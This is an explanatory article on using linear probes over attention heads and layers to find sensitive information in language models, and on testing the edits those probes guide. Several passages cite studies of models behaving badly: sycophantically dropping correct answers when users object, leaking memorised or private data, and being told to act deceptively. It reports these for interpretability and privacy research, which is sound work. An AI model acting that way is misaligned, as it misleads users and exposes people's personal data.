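# Using linear probes on attention heads and layers to locate sensitive information in language models, and validating the edits they guide

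## Attention heads, linear probes and the kinds of sensitive information

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. If a probe can predict from the activations at one point whether a prompt contains an email address, those activations carry information about email addresses. Researchers train a separate probe for every layer of a language model, or for every attention head within the layers, and engineers use the probes' scores to decide which parts of the model to change. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful, chooses attention heads this way, and privacy researchers have since used similar scores to stop models from revealing personal data.

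A high probe score for an attention head or layer does not by itself show that the model uses the information, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's output. An edit can also suppress an answer while leaving the underlying information in the model. The conclusions a score can support depend on where in the model the probe read and what its labels meant.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

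Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

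Each part of a layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This makes information harder to locate, because a probe that succeeds at layer 20 may be detecting something that layer 3 added.

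The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. To compute its output at position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a weight A_ij, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the vector x_j at each position by a matrix of its own, W_V, and takes the weighted sum:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V

The vector z_i is the head's output. Suppose the prompt is "The email address of Jane Doe is". A head that puts most of its weight on "Doe" while processing "is" will carry some information about the name to the position where the model has to start predicting the address.

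Head outputs are short. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used 8 heads of 64 numbers each. The layer lays the head outputs for a position end to end, here giving 512 numbers, and multiplies them by one more matrix, the output projection W_O, before anything reaches the residual stream. With H heads:

attention output = Concat(z¹, z², …, z^H) W_O

As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut W_O into blocks, one per head, and write the same result as a sum:

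attention output = z¹W_O¹ + z²W_O² + … + z^H W_O^H

Before the multiplication, each head has its own section of the vector. Numbers 1 to 64 belong to the first head and 65 to 128 to the second, so a researcher can read or overwrite one head's section without changing the others. After the multiplication, each number is a sum of contributions from every head, and the individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum. If two heads contribute 3 and −1 to an entry, the residual stream receives 2, the same as if they had contributed 5 and −3. To find one head's contribution, a researcher has to compute it from that head's output.

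Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for switching off single heads and found that it mistakenly zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention output after W_O had mixed the heads. Huang then tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, zeroing the slice once after W_O and once before it, which is the correct method, and measured the damage on a simple word-copying task. The effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A probe map built from slices taken after W_O would have the same defect, because its cells would be labeled as heads but describe arbitrary groups of output dimensions.

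### Linear probes

Let h be the activation under test, either one head output or the residual stream at one layer, at some chosen token position. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The offset b is a single number, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the label is positive.

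Real activations have at least dozens of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), b = −0.2, and a positive label means "this prompt contains a phone number". For a prompt with activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9, and sigmoid(0.9) gives a probability of about 0.71 that the prompt contains a phone number. For a second prompt, with h = (−1, 1, 1), the sum is −1.1 and the probability is about 0.25.

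Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, but does not change the language model. Moving h in the direction of w raises p, so many editing methods reuse w as a steering vector, a fixed vector that they add to the activations while the model generates text.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they tested, the probes' error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 94% near the input to 31% at the last block. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two earlier studies, both from 2015, that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

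Probes on deeper layers of ResNet-50 did better, even though each layer is computed from the one before it and so cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that a linear probe measures how accessible information is, and a network can make information more accessible while discarding much of it. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the picture would help someone who has to run away. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

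### Four meanings of "sensitive information"

Much of the privacy literature starts from personally identifiable information (PII), data that can re-identify an individual. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) distinguish direct identifiers, such as a name or phone number, from quasi-identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. According to figures they cite, gender, birth date and postal code together re-identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

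A definition like this specifies which facts are sensitive, but not what a probe should detect. A patient's diagnosis, for example, may be in the prompt, or the model may guess it from a question about insulin doses or have memorised it from a record in the training data. The model may also have the diagnosis legitimately, as a clinic's assistant would, and need to refuse to disclose it when an employer asks. A probe for each situation needs its own labels, and a probe that does well in one may be useless in another.

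Sensitive text in the prompt is the easiest to label, because the researcher can put it there. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted personal information into half of a set of long documents and trained detectors on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B to tell the two halves apart. Two detectors that could respond to individual positions in the text reached 100% accuracy on 100 test documents. A third, a small neural network that received only one pooled vector per document, reached 72%, because pooling over a whole document largely obscured the information.

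For inferred attributes, the label describes the person, who may never have stated the attribute. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports probes for attributes such as age, religion and employment status, trained on two collections of conversations. For nearly all the conversation datasets, the probes beat simple baselines in some of the later layers of a Gemma and a Llama model. The interpretation of such results depends heavily on where the conversations came from. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Their users were language models playing assigned roles. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model, and got accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98.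 Garg concludes that the model may well represent its user internally, but that these scores cannot establish this because the role-players had revealed the attributes in the text.

Memorised facts differ from both, since the item need not appear in the prompt. The best-documented measurement for personal data uses Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile for email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers and checked 1,750 of the hits by hand, which left 483 genuine items. They then gave the model up to 80 of the tokens that precede each item there and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of the 483 items verbatim. The rate was 19.63% for email addresses and 14.17% for IP addresses, but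 only 3% to 5% for phone numbers. Even the smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of the items.

The figure is a rate for one kind of prompt, and other prompts might draw out items that this one missed. On the other hand, some hits may not be pure recall, because some of the 80-token passages may contain a strong clue, such as the owner's name just before an address built from it.

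Memorised facts are harder to label, because a label such as "contains an email address" doesn't fit them. *LUMOS* (2026) shows one way to do it, using each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. The incorrect answer comes from the model's own mistakes where there are any. The probe has to tell the two versions apart from the activation at the last token. This tests whether the model's activations distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one when both are supplied, but not whether the model would produce the correct answer unaided.

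Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, show how easily the two kinds of label can differ. They wanted to stop models from leaking email addresses memorised from a corporate email archive. To choose which layer to edit, they trained probes to separate text containing an email address from text without one. Such a probe finds the layer where the presence of an address is easiest to detect, which may not be the layer that produces a memorised address. Their edits at the chosen layer did reduce leakage, but the probe scores alone were no reason to expect this.

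*Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) probes individual heads for the decision to disclose or refuse, meaning whether an assistant should share a piece of user data given the task and the user's own privacy policy. The labels record the correct decision, which often differs from the model's. When the policy required Qwen2.5-7B to withhold data that would otherwise have been right to share, the model behaved as it did without the policy in 51.25% of cases on average. A probe could in principle score well on these labels just by detecting the policy in the prompt, even when the policy doesn't change what the model does.

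Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) found the same gap in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*. Their probes separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing almost perfectly on constructed examples, yet Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. The probing prompts called for a judgement and the role-plays called for a reply in character, so the change of prompt may explain part of the gap. Either way, a researcher looking for the model's decision has to label each example with what the model did.

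### What a study may claim

Reports of probe-guided edits tend to slide between claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The information is decodable here. A probe predicts it from the activations at this place, on examples outside its training data.
2. The model uses it here. Removing or changing the information at this place alters the output.
3. Editing here works. A particular edit reduces the unwanted behaviour on fresh prompts, and does so better than the same edit at other places.
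4. The effect is specific. The edit changes the target behaviour more than it changes unrelated behaviour.
5. The model stores the information here and nowhere else. After the edit, nobody can recover the information by other prompts, from other layers or by further training.

Showing that a model uses information requires evidence beyond a probe's ability to detect it. Belinkov explains that researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps, and that the probe's accuracy does not take the model's own predictions into account. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes whether a model uses a direction from whether a probe can find it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could tell whether the name signed under a prompt was male or female with up to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but the names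 had no effect on the model's answers.

Evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds is not enough to produce a working edit. Wang and colleagues found three directions related to privacy norms. Pushing the activations along all three together cut leakage by 89%, but pushing them along single directions increased it.

An edit that works may also affect more than its target. In the corrected version of the GPT-2 experiment, Huang picked the five heads that mattered most for copying words, and switching them off did far more harm than switching off random heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it became weaker in a larger rerun. Huang uses a similar scale of evidence, with levels for correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific contribution and mechanistic role, and places the result at the third level, intervention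 effect.

Huang's top level of claim is about what a head computes, whereas the top claim for privacy is that the information has been deleted. Deletion is by far the hardest claim to support because it covers places nobody has checked and recovery methods nobody has tried. It also makes sense only for memorised facts. When Kim and colleagues edit the selected heads so that an assistant refuses to reveal a user's medication, the medication is still in the prompt.

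## Training a probe on every head and reading the resulting map

Mapping every head in a model with 7 billion parameters usually takes about a thousand probes. Each probe is tiny and quick to fit. The hard parts are choosing the examples and interpreting a thousand scores at once.

### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of choosing attention heads by probe score, with the aim of making a model more truthful. Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B gave many false answers to a set of trick questions. Yet probes on its activations separated true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points above the model's accuracy in answering. Li and colleagues hoped to close this gap by pushing the activations toward "true" as the model generated its answers.

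The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. Each has several true and several false answers, giving 5,918 question-answer pairs. Li and colleagues ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token, before W_O. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair yielded 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers. They trained one logistic probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. The most accurate probe, on head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3%. In every layer, many heads' probes did no better than chance.

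For the edit, they ranked the heads by accuracy, took the top K and shifted the output z of each selected head:

z → z + α σ θ

Here θ is a unit vector in the head's 128-dimensional space, pointing from false answers toward true ones. The standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction is σ, so each head's shift is proportional to its normal variation. The strength α is the same for every head. The model repeats the shift at each token it generates. After trying several values on a tenth of the questions, Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15.

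Because W_O only multiplies and adds, the shifts within one layer add up to a constant vector in the residual stream:

α Σ_h σ_h θ_h W_O^h (summing over the selected heads in that layer)

An engineer can store this vector in the model's weights as a bias, so the edit needs almost no extra computation. The edit also adds the same vector with the same strength on every prompt, including those the model would have answered correctly anyway.

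Li and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, since a model could otherwise score well by always replying "I have no comment". Unedited LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. Shifting activations along the probe's weights raised the score to 34.8%, and shifting them along the difference between the average true and average false activations raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%. In their other experiments, they therefore used the probes only to choose the heads and took the direction from the averages.

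They also compared the selected heads with two alternatives, each at its own best strength:

| Where they pushed | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Prediction loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| All 1,024 heads | 35.4% | 37.1% | 2.19 |
| Single entries with the largest probe weights | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 |
| Top 48 heads | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 |

The single entries came from one large probe on the outputs of all heads together, which reached 84.4%, barely more than the best head alone. Pushing those entries produced the most truthful answers. But only about 71% of the answers were still informative (the first column divided by the second), and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

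Pushing 48 selected heads worked better than pushing all of them, but that doesn't show the probes chose the right 48. Li and colleagues' random control changed the direction of the push but kept the same heads, so it can't rule out that 48 randomly chosen heads would have done as well.

The scores are now out of date, and the method has had mixed results on later models. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) applied it to toxic language. Toxicity fell by 57% in Mistral-7B but rose by 38% in a DeepSeek model and by 10% in a Llama model, both of similar size.

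### Choosing the examples and the token position

The labels used to train the probes determine what the map shows. Li and colleagues labelled each answer as true or false, regardless of what the model would have answered. An engineer who wants to stop a model from reciting memorised addresses has to label the model's behaviour instead, by running it on every prompt and recording whether it produced the address. This is slower than labelling the prompts themselves, and leaks may be so rare that the engineer finds only a few dozen positive examples.

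Positive and negative examples should differ in the labelled property and little else. If the positive prompts contain phone numbers and the negative ones contain no numbers, a probe can succeed by detecting digits. A better negative for "Her phone number is 555-0142" is "Her order number is 555-0142", which differs by one word.

A single word can still be enough for a probe, so it matters which tokens the probe reads. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs for detecting deception from 306 true statements. The instructions call the assistant honest in one half of each pair and deceptive in the other, and the assistant then begins the same true statement in both. Because the instructions contain the label as a word, Bajwa and Poesio trained their probes only on the tokens of the statement, 7 out of 56 in the example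 they print. This prevents the probe from reading the label directly but can't remove every shortcut, since attention heads copy information forward and the activations at those 7 tokens may hold a trace of the word "deceptive". Baselines that use only the wording can measure how well such cues predict the label on their own.

Some negative examples should be easy to mistake for positives. In Bajwa and Poesio's work on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false claims, 29% of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had learned to detect agreement would misclassify these. The privacy equivalent would be prompts where the assistant appropriately shares an address.

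Each example has many tokens, but a plain probe takes one vector, usually the activation at the last token or an average over tokens. The last token suits labels about what the model will do next, such as whether it will recite an address, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to predict what follows. Wang and colleagues also read the final token, in their case of a template that asked for a judgement about privacy. An average suits information spread over the text.

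Bajwa and Poesio compared averaging over tokens with using only the last token, on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and with test data unlike the training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. For recognising high-stakes conversations, such as a request for help with a failing dam, averaging reached 0.774 and the last token only 0.687. For sycophancy, a last-token probe came first with 0.879 and the averaging probes came last, because the replies followed a fixed template and differed almost only in their final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

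A third option is to let the probe learn how much weight to give each token. This did well on both tasks but was not the best on either, and it adds parameters that can overfit. Any average over tokens should exclude formatting tokens, which made up 53% of all tokens in the high-stakes training data and were identical in both classes.

### Recording, splitting, fitting and scoring

The engineer records the head outputs at the input to W_O and splits the vector into one section per head. One pass over the examples captures every head, so the probes can train on the stored outputs without running the language model again.

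Splitting these examples at random is risky because prompts about the same person resemble each other, and whether a model has memorised an address depends on the person. If prompts about Jane Doe fall on both sides of the split, a probe can score well by recognising Jane Doe. It can also score well by recognising templates if some produce more leaks than others. Li and colleagues describe a random split of their question-answer pairs, which could put two answers to one question on opposite sides. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) avoided this in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* by keeping all answers to a question together.

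Splitting by person and template at the same time leaves some data unused. For example, 100 people and 10 templates make 1,000 prompts. Holding out 20 people and 2 templates leaves 640 prompts for training and 40 for validation. The other 320 are excluded from both sets because they combine a person from the training set with a held-out template, or the reverse. Rotating the held-out groups recovers some of the lost data but requires more training runs. The engineer also needs a test set for the finished edit that was not used to choose the heads. Li and colleagues set aside half of the questions for this.

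Regularisation keeps the probe from memorising its training examples. The common form, called L2, adds a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises

(total prediction error) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Without one, 128 numbers per head are enough for a linear probe to separate 200 training examples perfectly almost every time, even if their labels are random. A residual-stream vector with 4,096 numbers leaves far more room for this. Training accuracy is therefore useless as a score.

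Bajwa and Poesio set λ to 10. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of λ = 1, as did *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a probe on every head of several models to predict false answers. Using one value for all heads keeps the scores comparable. Most of these studies also standardise each entry first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because the penalty would otherwise favour entries with large values. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training examples only. If the weights will later be used as a steering vector, dividing each one by its entry's standard deviation returns it to the model's units.

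Accuracy is the simplest score and works when the classes are balanced, but if 5% of prompts leak, a probe that always predicts "no leak" is 95% accurate. A smaller imbalance is easier to miss. Li and colleagues give 50% as the baseline for guessing, but TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers per question and 3.2 true ones, so always predicting "false" would score about 56%. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the probe orders the examples, not on a cut-off between "yes" and "no". Kim and colleagues ranked heads by AUROC for their privacy edits.

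The last step is to sort the heads by validation score and take the top K. Li and colleagues found K by trial. Tallini and colleagues score heads by how well a set of relevant words accounts for their output, and keep every head more than two standard deviations above the average. In Mistral-7B this selected about 42 of 1,024 heads. The rule avoids a search for K, but it would also select about 20 heads if the scores were pure noise.

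### Heads compared with the residual stream

The alternative is to train one probe per layer on the residual stream, which takes 32 probes instead of 1,024 and usually gives higher scores. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe to detect when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In Google's small Gemma-3-4B model, the residual-stream probe reached 99.6% at layer 15, while only a few individual heads scored high.

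Part of the advantage arises because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. A rise in probe accuracy across layers therefore shows by what depth the information has become readable, and a plateau afterwards shows only that later layers left it there. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), residual-stream probes for harmful content had an accuracy of at least 0.84 at every layer except layer 1, which gives an engineer almost no guidance on where to edit.

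A head's output contains only what that head adds to the residual stream, so it is a narrower target for a probe than the stream itself. But a high score doesn't mean that the head computed the information, because it may be copying something that an earlier MLP wrote. A head map has no cells for MLPs, so information that an MLP writes appears on the map only if a later head moves it.

For detection alone, probes on the residual stream are at least as good as probes on attention heads. Guo and colleagues averaged probe scores over all layers, once with the best head in each layer and once with the residual stream. On two of their three collections of true and false statements, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.005. On the third, the residual stream's AUROC was about 0.02 higher.

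Genadi and colleagues got better editing results from heads than from the residual stream. Without steering, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers when challenged. Steering the selected heads lowered this to 34.4%, while steering the residual stream left it at 41.2%, even though the residual-stream probe was nearly perfect. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering the selected heads lowered the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering the residual stream lowered it only to 44.2%. Steering the heads in random directions lowered the rate much less or raised it.

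### Sharp, diffuse and saturated maps

In a sharp map, a few heads score far above the rest. In Genadi and colleagues' map of Gemma-3-4B, the high scores are in a small group of heads in the middle layers, and their map of Llama-3.2-3B is sharper still. A sharp map is the most convenient result for an engineer because the gap between the high-scoring heads and the rest suggests how many to select.

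In a diffuse map, many heads have weak scores and there is no obvious cutoff. Miao and colleagues found this pattern when they probed DeepSeek-7B-Chat, which has 960 heads, on multiple-choice questions. Their probes were trained to predict how far the model's probability for an answer was from the ideal, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Because this target is a number, they scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. The probes were small neural networks with several layers, so they could pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

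The best head had an R² of only 0.085, and the average was 0.022. Miao and colleagues ranked the heads by R² and added up the scores. The top 48 heads accounted for 15.8% of the sum, and it took 526 heads, 55% of the total, to reach 80%.

The top 48 heads are 5% of the 960, so they held about three times as much of the signal as they would if it were spread evenly. The ranking therefore carried some information, but editing only those heads would leave most of the signal in place. In the paper's comparison, this model scored 48.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with Inference-Time Intervention and 50.8% without it. A diffuse signal would explain that result, though other explanations are possible.

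The percentages need some care because adding up scores for separate heads counts the same information twice when two heads carry it. The sum also includes only positive scores, so heads that score slightly above zero by chance make the signal look more spread out than it is.

In a saturated map, nearly every layer or head scores close to the maximum. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Heads can saturate too. Guo and colleagues tested heads in Llama-3.1-8B on a collection of simple true and false statements. Averaging the results for the best head in each layer gave an AUROC of 0.975, and doing the same for the worst heads gave 0.962. Sometimes hundreds of heads tie at perfect accuracy, and their order in the ranking then depends only on how the software breaks ties.

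Saturation usually means the examples are too easy. The remedy is to score the same probes on harder data, such as examples from new templates or another source. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes fell from 0.996 to 0.571 on such data. In the harmfulness study, where the layer curve was flat, the researchers used probe accuracy on out-of-distribution data to choose five layers to edit.

### The best of 1,024 useless probes

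A map with a few high scores can also arise from nothing. Suppose that no head carries any information about the label, and that the engineer validates on 200 examples, half of them positive. Each probe is then tossing a coin 200 times. The standard deviation of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. A single useless probe will rarely score above 57%, which is two standard deviations over 50%. But the engineer looks at 1,024 probes and picks the best. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, and 50 + 3.25 × 3.5 is about 61%.

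An engineer should expect the best head to score 61% even when the model contains nothing of interest. The top 48 heads would average about 57%, which looks like a modest but consistent signal, yet they would all fall back to 50% on new prompts.

Li et al. and Genadi et al. both sort the heads within each layer by accuracy before colouring the map. Sorting can add to the impression of a pattern, because even 32 useless heads would form a smooth gradient from about 57% down to 43%.

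More validation data shrinks the problem. With 2,000 examples, the best useless probe would reach only about 54%. Li and colleagues' best head scored 83.3%, which is too high to be due to chance. They validated on a fifth of the data, roughly 1,180 pairs from 817 questions. Even if all the answers to a question counted as a single example, the best of 1,024 useless probes would reach about 63%, or a few points more because the classes are uneven. The scores of lower-ranked heads may still be due to chance.

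The 61% figure is based on the assumption that the probes are independent, but they aren't. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, later layers read what earlier ones wrote, and all the probes are tested on the same validation examples. Guo and colleagues found that, in three models, the predictions of different heads in the same layer had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads in a layer had an effective rank below four, meaning that they varied like fewer than four independent heads.

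If the whole model behaved that way, there would be about 128 independent chances of a lucky score instead of 1,024, and the best useless probe would average about 59%. But Guo and colleagues measured heads that share a real signal, and useless heads may overlap more or less than those do. Overlap also means that a quirk of the validation prompts that raises one head's score will raise the scores of other heads with similar outputs, producing a cluster of high scores that can be mistaken for evidence of a real signal.

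Shuffling the labels gives the right threshold without assuming that the heads are independent. The engineer randomly reassigns the existing labels to the examples, retrains all 1,024 probes and records the highest validation score. Repeating this several hundred times shows how high the best head scores by chance. The activations don't change, so these scores account for any overlap between heads. To be treated as more than chance, a head's score should be above the value that only 5% of the shuffled searches exceed. With 200 examples and independent heads, that value would be about 64%.

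The threshold is fair only if the shuffled labels keep the structure of the real ones and each repetition includes every choice the engineer made by looking at validation scores. If all prompts about a person share a label, the shuffle must reassign labels by person rather than by prompt. If the engineer tried three token positions for each of the 1,024 heads and kept the best, each repetition must search all 3,072 probes too.

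*Reasoning Theater* (2026) includes a simple test related to this one. Its probes predicted which option DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Probes that learned how to weight the tokens reached 88% at their best layer. The same kind of probe with random labels reached 28.2% at its best layer, slightly above guessing, as expected when taking the highest of many scores. A plain linear probe reached 31.9%, which is 6.9 points above guessing but only 3.7 above the random-label score. It would take many repetitions with random labels to tell whether that reflects a weak but real signal.

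A head can pass the threshold partly by luck, since the ranking favours heads that happened to do well on the validation examples. The ranking can also change with the training data. Guo and colleagues selected the single best layer using each of five overlapping training sets, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. All five sets gave the same layer in only 4 of the 18 combinations, and in one case they gave five different layers. Before editing, an engineer should therefore repeat the ranking on several splits, keep the heads that recur, and score those again on people and templates not used in the search.

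## Checking that a probe's score reflects the model

A head whose score passes the shuffled-label threshold does better than chance, but possibly for reasons that have little to do with the model. The probe may have memorised which names go with which label, or it may be picking up the wording of the prompt. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports scores for identifying which of ten emotions a text described, where guessing gives 10%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%, and the best real probe reached 63.6%. But a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached 54.6%. The best probe therefore beat guessing by 53.6 points but beat the word-counting classifier by only 9.

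### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to assign each word of an English text one of 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary one random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data.

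Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes scored almost the same on the real task. But the large nonlinear probes learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not help. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise too.

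A control task has a regularity that a probe can memorise and then apply to new examples. Ordinary label shuffling gives each example its own random label, so nothing a probe learns carries over, and every probe scores near chance on new examples however much it can memorise.

For prompts about people, the equivalent is to toss a coin once per person and use the result to label all of that person's prompts. A probe that recognises individuals will do well on these labels if the same people appear in training and validation. If the engineer has held the validation people out of training, the control score is 50% by design, so the control is uninformative.

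Templates are harder to hold out because there are usually few of them, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for labels on whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design that would also apply to templates. Its probes predict success from a given position in a chain of reasoning, and success is more common at some positions than at others. One control gives all examples at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which keeps the position's success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

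A probe can score well just by recognising which template a prompt uses. Suppose one template makes a model leak an address in 60 of 100 prompts, and another in 10 of 100. A probe that recognises only the template would predict leaks with an AUROC of 0.77. It would score the same if the leak labels were shuffled within each template, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be zero.

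### An objection to selectivity

Control tasks assume that activations can't contain random labels, so the control score should measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2 small by running the same kind of control task on a copy of the model with random weights. If the assumption were right, the control scores would be the same for both models.

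| Method | Control task, trained model | Control task, random weights | Real task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 69.6% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% |

All three control scores fell. The paper's own prompting method has no separate classifier and instead trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that makes the model itself produce the tag. On the trained model, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three (19.8 points, against 24.4 and 40.8), which should mean that it learns the most on its own. But on the random model it barely beat the 12.6% that always guessing the most common tag gives on the real task, so by that measure it learns the least.

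The contradiction is less strange given that the probe has to identify the word before it can look up the control task's tag, and how easily it can identify the word depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang had already seen a sign of this in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input.

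In a head map, every head gets the same kind of probe, so differences in selectivity come from the heads. A head that carries a person's name very clearly would make the control task's labels easy to memorise and so get low selectivity, even though the model might need that head to retrieve the person's address. It is safer to use a control task to choose the probe type and regularisation strength than to rank heads by selectivity.

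A copy of the model with random weights is also a useful baseline for the real task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the model's trained token embeddings and randomised the layers above them 100 times. Linear probes on the last layer of these randomised models still had an R² of about 0.38, and probes on the trained model did only slightly better. Much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings of the place names. The trained layers account only for a probe's gain over the randomised model.

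### Classifiers that see only the text

A more direct check is to train a classifier on the text alone. This is usually a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in each text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* accepts a probe as evidence about the model only if the probe at the best layer beats the strongest text-only baseline.

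How much of a probe's score survives this comparison depends on the topic:

- For sycophantic replies, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found word counts only 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC behind the probe in a Gemma model, and 0.03 to 0.08 behind in a Llama model.
- For toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, word counts alone had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). For sentiment, a method based on activations reached 0.97, which was 0.13 better than word counts.

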